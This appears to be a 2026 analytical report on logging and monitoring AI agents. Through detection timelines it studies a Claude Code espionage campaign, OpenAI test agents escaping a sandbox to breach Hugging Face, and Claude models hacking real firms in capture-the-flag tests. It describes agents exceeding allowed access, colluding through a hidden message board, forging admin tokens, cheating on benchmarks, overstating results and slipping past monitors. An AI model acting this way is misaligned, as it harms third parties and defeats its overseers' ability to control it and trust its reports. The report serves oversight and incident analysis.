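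Keeping a log this full is expensive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the links between a piece of information and the decisions it influenced are the most expensive part to record and search, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes efficient collection and storage as an open research problem. The results of tool calls also contain customers' data, so someone has to mask that data or restrict who can read it. A company that can't afford the full log should perhaps start with tool-call arguments, results and protected storage, because without them nobody can rule out theft.

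### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires this kind of logging. Article 12, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes, requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

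These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

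Even then, the law won't cover many agents, because "high-risk" refers mainly to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs sales reports falls outside the list, whatever passwords it holds. For the systems the law does cover, Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of each use and the people who checked the result. It doesn't specifically require companies to log tool arguments or link runs. A company could therefore comply with a log that doesn't show what its agent copied, unless technical standards or regulators require more.

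Six months is a sensible minimum but not a generous one, since about one in nine of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for longer. Some AI companies keep records for a much shorter time by default. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend something similar, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or would be more serious. The difficulty with such a rule is that if the detector misses a violation for 30 days, the record that could have exposed the miss is deleted. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements under which the companies normally store nothing.

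The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including one to report serious incidents. ComplexDiscovery reported in July that the EU's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft code of practice that would have these developers report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", which depends on what the developer logged.

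### An attack spread over many sessions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, peaking at several operations a second.

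In this case, the instructions and the model's reasoning, two of the most informative fields in a log, could have misled a reviewer. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so the instructions described a legitimate job. They also divided the work into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so even an accurate record of the model's reasoning about one task could have looked innocent. A reviewer who judged each session by itself could therefore have passed every one. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

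The sessions lacked the links that a company can add to its own agents' logs. The attackers' software kept track of the whole operation and combined the results, while Claude received one piece at a time. Anthropic's investigators had to reconstruct the operation from the provider's side, which took ten days, and they banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic does not explain how they linked the sessions, though researchers have since built detectors for that task. It also does not give the date of the first malicious request, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay.

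The transcripts were also unreliable evidence of success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so a count of break-ins based only on its reports would have been too high. In other respects the transcripts would undercount, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not with other tools. To know what the spies took, an investigator would also need the victims' logs.

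Banning the accounts ended the group's use of Claude through them, but this was only limited containment. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed the access it had gained to other teams for longer operations, and those teams would not have needed Claude to use a stolen password.

### OpenAI's monitor and the detection rate nobody knows

A company can monitor its own agents more easily because it controls the software and can log everything. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that one of the company's own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agents' actions and internal reasoning. It checks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9%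 of its internal coding traffic, and that the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

In March 2026, the monitor read each session shortly after it ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a four-hour session, the monitor would start reading almost four hours later, too late to stop the action but soon enough to limit a slow-moving problem. That is still far quicker than the median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations.

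OpenAI reported that some agents had tried to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. It attributed this mostly to an excessive drive to finish the task. It reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming (secretly working towards a goal of the model's own) or deliberately poor work.

The strength of that last finding depends almost entirely on the detection rate, because coverage is nearly complete. With the same illustrative 20% prior and coverage of 0.999, silence lowers the chance of misuse to 2.5% if the detection rate is 0.9, but only to 11.1% if it is 0.5.

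OpenAI's one piece of evidence about the rate was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported, as well as others. This is a real test because the employees found their cases independently. But it only covers conduct that a busy employee would notice, and sabotage by an agent trying to hide it would be much harder to spot. It would be better to plant realistic examples of sabotage in the traffic and count how many the monitor caught.

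If a company uses its newest model to check agents built on that same model, both may also share the same blind spots. OpenAI says it runs several monitors over each session, including older models. With coverage this high, a second check of the same records helps much more than in the earlier example. If a second monitor caught half of what the first one missed, a detection rate of 0.5 would rise to 0.75, and the chance of misuse when no alert is raised would fall from 11.1% to 5.9%. The gain is smaller if the monitors tend to miss the same things, which seems likely for models from one company.

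The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which may be exactly where an agent has unusual access.

### The incidents that someone caught

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has collected incidents from several companies in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 by June 2026. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review.

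METR reports that none of the agents in the 44 listed incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs, "so routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied". This is good evidence that the records of such incidents usually survive, and that a company that had one of these incidents and kept its transcripts could have found evidence of it there.

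METR's catalogue is much weaker evidence about incidents in general, because it includes only cases that someone caught. An agent that erased its tracks well would be missing from both the company's alerts and the catalogue. METR acknowledges this and warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The sources of the 44 cases also limit what anyone can calculate from them. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of a larger set that included more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR's wider assessment also covered Google and Meta, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but none of the cases came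 from either company's public documents. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic publishes more, so ranking companies by this list would make Anthropic look worse for doing so.

METR argues that a monitor reading these transcripts could have caught the incidents "if applied", which leaves open how many companies have such a monitor, how much it reads and how soon. METR also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge, though it judged that they were still far from able to make one withstand a determined effort to shut it down. Any safety margin this provides depends on monitoring good enough for someone to notice the deployment and make that effort.

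### April 2026: outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own and other widely used software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few outsiders had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement.

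They belonged to a private online forum, and one reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had seen. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence of access, and Anthropic did not publicly dispute it. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

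Anthropic's statement covers how far the group got, but not what they did with the model. With this model, misuse was the greater danger, because someone could use it to prepare an attack without touching any other Anthropic system.

The claim that the group used Mythos harmlessly came from the group's side. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account that they were "building simple websites", and The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* repeats Bloomberg's report that they did not use the model for cybersecurity. Many outlets carried this account, but they took it from Bloomberg, so their coverage adds no evidence. The screenshots don't settle how the group used the model either, because the group chose what to show.

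The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a claim that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Anthropic investigating claim of unauthorised access to Mythos AI tool*, a summary of a BBC story, reports that the group avoided hacking tasks to lower the chance of detection. If that is true, the group had a believable reason for restraint, but that restraint depended on their belief that Anthropic was watching and might have ended without it.

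Others made claims that went beyond the evidence, in both directions. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reported that, according to a spokesperson, the breach "has been contained" within the contractor's environment. That is a stronger claim than having no evidence of spread, and containment would also require that the group had lost its access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who argued that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. He reasonably noted that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, which raises the prior probability of a leak, but he offered no record of Chinese access.

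Four kinds of record would test the claim of harmless use:

- **Prompts and outputs from every account involved, from 7 April until the access ended.** These would show whether anyone asked the model to find or exploit flaws.
- **The contractor's login records, with the person and device behind each session.** If the group shared a worker's credentials, these would be needed to separate their use from legitimate work.
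- **Tool calls, with their results, and outgoing traffic.** These would show whether anyone ran the model's code against a real system or sent it elsewhere.
- **Access logs for Anthropic's other unreleased models.** These would test the claim of wider access.

Anthropic may not be able to search some of these records itself. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reported that the activity appeared to involve an external development platform rather than Anthropic's main service for customers. If so, the contractor may hold the login and traffic records, and its logging may be better or worse than Anthropic's. The prompts from 7 April should still have been available when Anthropic was investigating by 21 April, since its usual 30-day retention period, if it applied, would have kept them until 7 May.

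Anthropic does not appear to have published what the investigation found. The public record therefore establishes that the group had access, but not whether it misused that access. The group may have only built simple websites, but outsiders don't have the records to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed on 23 April that the group still had access, and no public source gives the date when it ended.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests that a more useful statement would specify the version of the policy it applies, the period it covers, the record behind it and who wrote that record. Anthropic's statement lacked most of this, which is understandable in the first days of an investigation. A later statement could have given the dates of the first and last unauthorised sessions, the share of all unauthorised sessions for which full prompts and outputs survived, and the number that involved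 security work.

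## May to July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Outsiders can check far more about this incident than about the previous one because both companies published timelines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report a month later. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

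The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment intended to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to know what they could do. The agents still needed software packages, which they got from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its own network. Many agents shared one password for it.

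The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up on them. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. It still counts as misuse as this report uses the term, because the agents took data and changed systems.

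### What a team saw in late May

The earliest trace that OpenAI has found is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there, asking any other agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. They didn't need to break anything to use it, because the shared password let them write files. On 26 May, at 18:24, agents first used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. (All times here are UTC.)

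Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it did next, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board in early July.

A likely reason is that, as OpenAI writes, agents can behave in new ways that don't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. A research team might see agents leaving each other notes as a curious result of training, while a security team would want to know how the agents got onto the internet. If nobody has decided which team is responsible, each can reasonably assume that the other is.

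The logs also contained incidents that the team had not reported seeing. In May, about eight weeks before the break-in, agents twice gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face accounts. They used access tokens, which work much like passwords, that the owners had accidentally left on the public web. The agents used them first to look for a file and later to create repositories. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the second episode is connected with the July attack, and that the episode came from an unrelated research workload.

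OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found a subtler warning sign. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious ones, such as messages passing on data, had risen sharply. Anyone who counted the messages without grading their severity would have missed the increase.

### 27 June: a good diagnosis and a bad decision

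On Friday 26 June, at 20:15, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

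OpenAI does not explain the advice, but the alert probably seemed to have an innocent explanation. ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack, so a port sweep during a run can look like the test working as planned. But knowing the source of the traffic wasn't enough to tell whether the agents had permission to send it. OpenAI had asked them to attack their assigned targets, and the package store wasn't one of them.

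OpenAI also seems to have stopped searching too soon because of this explanation. The two new administrator accounts were already on the server and would have appeared in a list of its accounts. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only in its next investigation, eight days later.

Pausing the run would have lost OpenAI little, since it could repeat the test. A pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of a serious escape is greater than the loss from pausing divided by the loss from an escape. Here, the pause would have lost a few hours of computing, while an escape could mean a break-in at another company, so the threshold was very low. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a fair judgement of the on-call staff would require the number of similar alerts they had rightly dismissed that summer, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals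 "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

### 5 July: a repair that lasted two days

The agents' traffic overloaded the Artifactory server, making it unavailable late on 4 July. Staff noticed unusual activity while restoring it and opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. This time they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

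The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website. The repair had lasted 46 hours and 50 minutes, but the tests had been running for at most about a day of that time.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw that gave the agents administrator rights, removed the shared password from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. But it had not changed the layout, so the sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. The agents needed only one more flaw in Artifactory, and they found one that JFrog didn't know about.

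Rebuilding the server also did not change the model or remove any habits it had already learned. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents had started a new message board in a different form from the old one. The research model behind them had been in training during the weeks when the first board and the internet route were open.

The July responders might have thought of this if they had known what their colleagues had worked out in June. OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detection and response at the time. They therefore treated the incident as an ordinary server break-in, and for a break-in of that kind their response was fairly prompt and thorough.

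At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was early but weak evidence that the repair had worked. Even if the three had been a random sample of everything an agent might try, they would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They also came a day before the cyber tests restarted, so the agents with the most reason to get out were not running.

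OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, although the agents did many things that could have triggered one. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. New administrator accounts are rare, and servers routinely log them. Sending an alert for each one to somebody who knew which accounts were legitimate would have been a simple way to detect the agents' activity.

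### What Hugging Face's detectors saw

The agents first succeeded against Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when one of the company's servers processed a malicious dataset and returned secrets from its settings. For the next eleven and a half hours, the agents could read files but not run commands. They ran their first command at 16:07, and within another 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off the network access.

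The detection delay was therefore less than 57 hours and 36 minutes. That is good by conventional standards, well under Mandiant's median and slightly under Sophos's. But the agents took only about a day to get from their first success to administrator access, and much of that progress came on a Saturday night.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze, counts 17,613 recovered actions by the agents, about two thirds of them on the Saturday and Sunday. Most achieved nothing. In extracts from the timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

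Several of Hugging Face's security layers detected something, including the software that watches running programs and the central system that collects alerts. Sources disagree about what went wrong next. According to noze, nobody connected the signals during the attack, and the alerts were never given a high enough severity. According to *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not*, a blog post by the vendor Safe Security, the system connected the signals correctly but then classified the result as routine. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributes the discovery to the correlation of signals, which the company sorts with the help of a language model.

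These accounts are easiest to reconcile if the connection was made, but late or at too low a severity to alert a responder. Hugging Face's remedy fits that reading. It changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had mattered.

In a summary for SANS, a security training institute, Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the breach, writes that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Events that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence together. If an attack is under way on one day in 10,000, and a certain odd event is twice as likely on such a day as on a normal one, a single event raises the chance of an attack to only 1 in 5,000, and an analyst is right to ignore it. A system that judges each event separately would arrive at that same low figure every time, but ten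 independent events together raise the chance to about 9%, and fifteen raise it to 77%.

The clues need to be independent because a single broken script can produce fifteen odd events. If the system counts those as separate clues, it will wake people for a false alarm. Companies set their thresholds high partly to avoid this.

Some of the attack happened where Hugging Face had no detectors. On 9 July the agents took over a server rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server and matched them with their own. Much of the published timeline depends on the retrieved logs, so other victims may not be able to produce one as good.

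Even a complete log was hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Investigators found the rest after decoding the traffic. A company that stopped after the simple search would have left three quarters of its stolen passwords working.

The investigators tried to use commercial AI models to help them read the log, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying it out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the work in hours. The company says this would usually take days. The agents had also scattered pieces of benchmark code that looked just like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee reports that Hugging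 Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to sort the harmless pieces from the dangerous ones.

### 19 and 20 July: two investigations of the same incident

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and said it didn't know which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

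At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity linked to Artifactory. The activity came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, which means its monitors never detected that intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that Sunday, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or from the police, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack to them.

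Some of the agents that day used a key stolen six days earlier. At 08:46 on 13 July, other agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign its login tokens and used it to forge an administrator's token. They left the key, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The later agents, which came from a different test and ran on a different model, found the key there and made themselves a new administrator token.

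As in the Storm-0558 case, only replacing the key would have shut the intruders out, but OpenAI didn't yet know that anyone had stolen it. Detection was harder than in Microsoft's case because Artifactory's key was still in daily use. An investigator would have had to compare the tokens people presented with those the server had issued.

The agents continued after the alert on 19 July. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 they took control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned ExploitGym challenge, apparently by the intended route. Responders began to stop the runs three minutes later.

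Early on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison drew up from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face then reported that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had come up in its own investigation. Each company needed the other's evidence to work out that OpenAI's agents were the attacker.

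### How long it took

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message-board note, 12 May, 17:06 | Security incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | 54 days |
| First internet access through Artifactory, 26 May, 18:24 | Security incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | 40 days |
| Administrator control of Artifactory, 26 June, 20:15 | Security incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| Internet access regained, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
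| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | about 9 days |
| Signing key stolen, 13 July, 08:46 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 6 days 3 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin to stop the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The first three delays depend heavily on who counts as "someone responsible". OpenAI recognised the forbidden internet access almost as soon as it began if the team that noticed the message board in late May counts, but the delay was 40 days if only people with the authority and knowledge to stop it count. A company that reported the shorter figure would describe its monitoring accurately but give a very misleading idea of its safety.

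The last row is the easiest to improve. The agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so stopping the runs within two hours would have prevented it. All of OpenAI's dated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend. That may be chance, but it is a reason to measure response times on weekends as well as weekdays.

The starting times in the table are less certain than they look. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of the rented server from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code they ran there to 08:30, four and a half hours later. The two companies may be counting different events. If they aren't, Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because its investigators had logs from the server. The difference is small compared with a delay of eleven days, but it would matter a great deal when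 testing a monitor meant to react within minutes.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI now uses AI models to read the reasoning and actions of agents in its tests as well as in its coding work. It claims that if this chain-of-thought monitoring had been running at the time, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

OpenAI's monitor did not cover any of the ExploitGym runs, so the lack of alerts about them proved nothing. OpenAI explains that its monitoring had concentrated on the coding agents its staff use, which is the traffic behind the 99.9% coverage it announced in March. That figure may well have been accurate, but it left out the agents that had been told to hack with their filters switched off.

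If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the claim about July requires only that the monitor would have paged OpenAI before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had been back on the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, so the monitor had more than 52 hours to raise an alert. In that time the agents took control of machines beneath their sandboxes, broke into the rented server and used a stranger's password to store files on an outside service. OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, and that none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs its monitors read.

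The monitor also needed to catch only one of them. Redwood Research estimates that roughly 1,200 agents should have been isolated. If 100 agents had misbehaved by 10 July and the monitor had a 5% chance of detecting each, it would have had a 99.4% chance of detecting at least one, provided that its misses were independent. They probably aren't, since a monitor that misreads one agent's plan is likely to misread another's. OpenAI's claim is still probably true, but it is little help in estimating the monitor's detection rate, because even a mediocre monitor could have caught one agent out of so many.

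OpenAI also knew what to look for, and it writes that hindsight has improved its recall (detection rate) for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. It is describing its searches of old transcripts, and doesn't say whether the monitor it has deployed benefited from the same work. If it did, testing the monitor on the July transcripts could overstate how well it detects unfamiliar behaviour.

False alarms are the bigger gap. OpenAI points out that the filters it uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But those filters would also have flagged agents that were hacking their assigned targets as instructed, and the hard part is telling those agents from one that is attacking the wrong machine. A detector that flags hacking would go off in every run of a hacking test, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

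OpenAI's trial of another safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, is more informative. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July transcript that OpenAI tried. But OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tried or what share of harmless actions the model would have stopped.

A correct page helps only if responders act on it. On 27 June a tool raised the alarm and responders understood much of what was happening, but the run continued. A page on 9 July could have had the same result, though OpenAI has since told staff to pause activity they can't quickly show to be harmless. In the claim's favour, responders on 19 July began stopping the runs in less than six hours. If they had reacted as quickly on 9 July, a day's warning would have been enough.

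Oddly, OpenAI doesn't claim more. Agents were already reaching the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A monitor that could recognise such conduct in July should also have recognised it in May and paged someone when the message board was two weeks old. OpenAI could check this by keeping the monitor's settings constant, running it over the transcripts from April to July mixed with ordinary ones, and publishing the date of the first useful alarm and the number of false ones. Outsiders haven't checked either, because the review by METR (2026) and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents.

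### What "no evidence" means for the poisoned image

According to OpenAI's report, agents worked from 9 July on replacing a software image in Artifactory with one of their own. An image is a ready-made package of software that a machine downloads and starts. The agents' version used the name of a trusted image, so a machine that asked for the trusted one could have received theirs and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the swap had succeeded, but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the substitute.

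The two findings depend on different records. The swap changed what was stored in Artifactory, so investigators could see the result. A download would appear only in Artifactory's request log, and a run only in the logs of the machine that started the image. OpenAI doesn't say which of these logs it searched, for what period, or whether any were incomplete. The period could be as long as eleven days, from 9 July until OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory on 20 July.

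Artifactory's own log is weaker evidence than the machines' start-up records would be, because agents had administrator control of the server from 13 July and could run code on it. The start-up records would be especially useful if they included a digital fingerprint of each image. The agent's transcript and the message board are a third source. The agent wanted the substitute to run on its own target so that it could complete its task. If that had worked, it would probably have mentioned it in the transcript or on the board, where agents posted about much smaller successes.

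Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a run was 20% before anyone searched, and that the server logs had a 70% chance of revealing it if it happened. Finding nothing in the logs lowers the chance of a run to 7%. If the transcripts had an independent 80% chance of revealing it and also contain nothing, the chance falls to 1.5%. OpenAI may have done both searches and have good grounds for its statement, but readers can't tell. The transcripts could also miss a run, since an unrelated workload might have run the image without the agent finding out.

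Hugging Face had stronger evidence for a similar claim. According to noze, it compared the fingerprints of its published images and packages with the expected ones, and they matched. Even if the logs are gone, a match is direct evidence that nobody has altered a file, as long as the intruder could not also alter the list of expected fingerprints.

The review's finding about source code is harder to interpret. The agents had permission to change code, and noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code) or branches (separate working copies). A month later, OpenAI described an agent that had modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge its change. The request was closed and the branch deleted before anything reached production. Both accounts can be correct if Hugging Face was describing what remained in its repositories. Its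 investigators would have needed the record of deletions to learn what had been removed.

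## July to October 2026: laboratories search their old records

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar, and it began searching its old test records on 23 July. By the end of the next day, it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. A week earlier, Anthropic was not aware of any attacks by its agents because it had not examined the transcripts closely enough.

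### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The incidents happened during tests of how well Claude can hack, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, an agent has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The security company Irregular built the exercises, and Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online and found three incidents, spread over six runs:

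- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its made-up target, but came across a real company with almost the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, which leaked the company's credentials. The model used them to get into one of the company's databases.
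- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A spot check of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion, as Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Two cases are too few to give a detection rate, but they show what published rates can leave out. Mandiant's finding that about half of victims detect an intrusion themselves covers only intrusions that somebody discovered, and these two might never have been discovered without Anthropic's search.

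Opus 4.7 came across user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the records of the company it attacked. CTF is the usual abbreviation for capture the flag, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left the accounts there. The only defence known to have reacted at the time was PyPI's automatic security system, which removed the malicious package in less than an hour.

### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

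Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had used an AI agent to search for them, a method it calls agentic search. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. The agents in those runs also had internet access, and one had broken into another organisation's systems in January.

That agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It then got into a third party's machine, found a password there and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials and read one person's private information before its computing budget ran out.

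In July, Anthropic believed that the 141,006 runs it had searched were all the runs in which Claude could have got online. It had missed some, and it has not published how many, so nobody outside the company can work out what share it searched. The missed runs also showed that the problem began before April, the start date implied by the July report.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, according to an assessment it published in early September. These included training runs, the logs of helper agents and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

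A first stage that costs little to run makes a search of this size practical, but the second stage can't recover anything the first one drops. If each stage catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the whole search catches 81%. Anthropic did not publish the catch rate for either stage, the number of transcripts Claude flagged in the second stage, or how many of those a person read.

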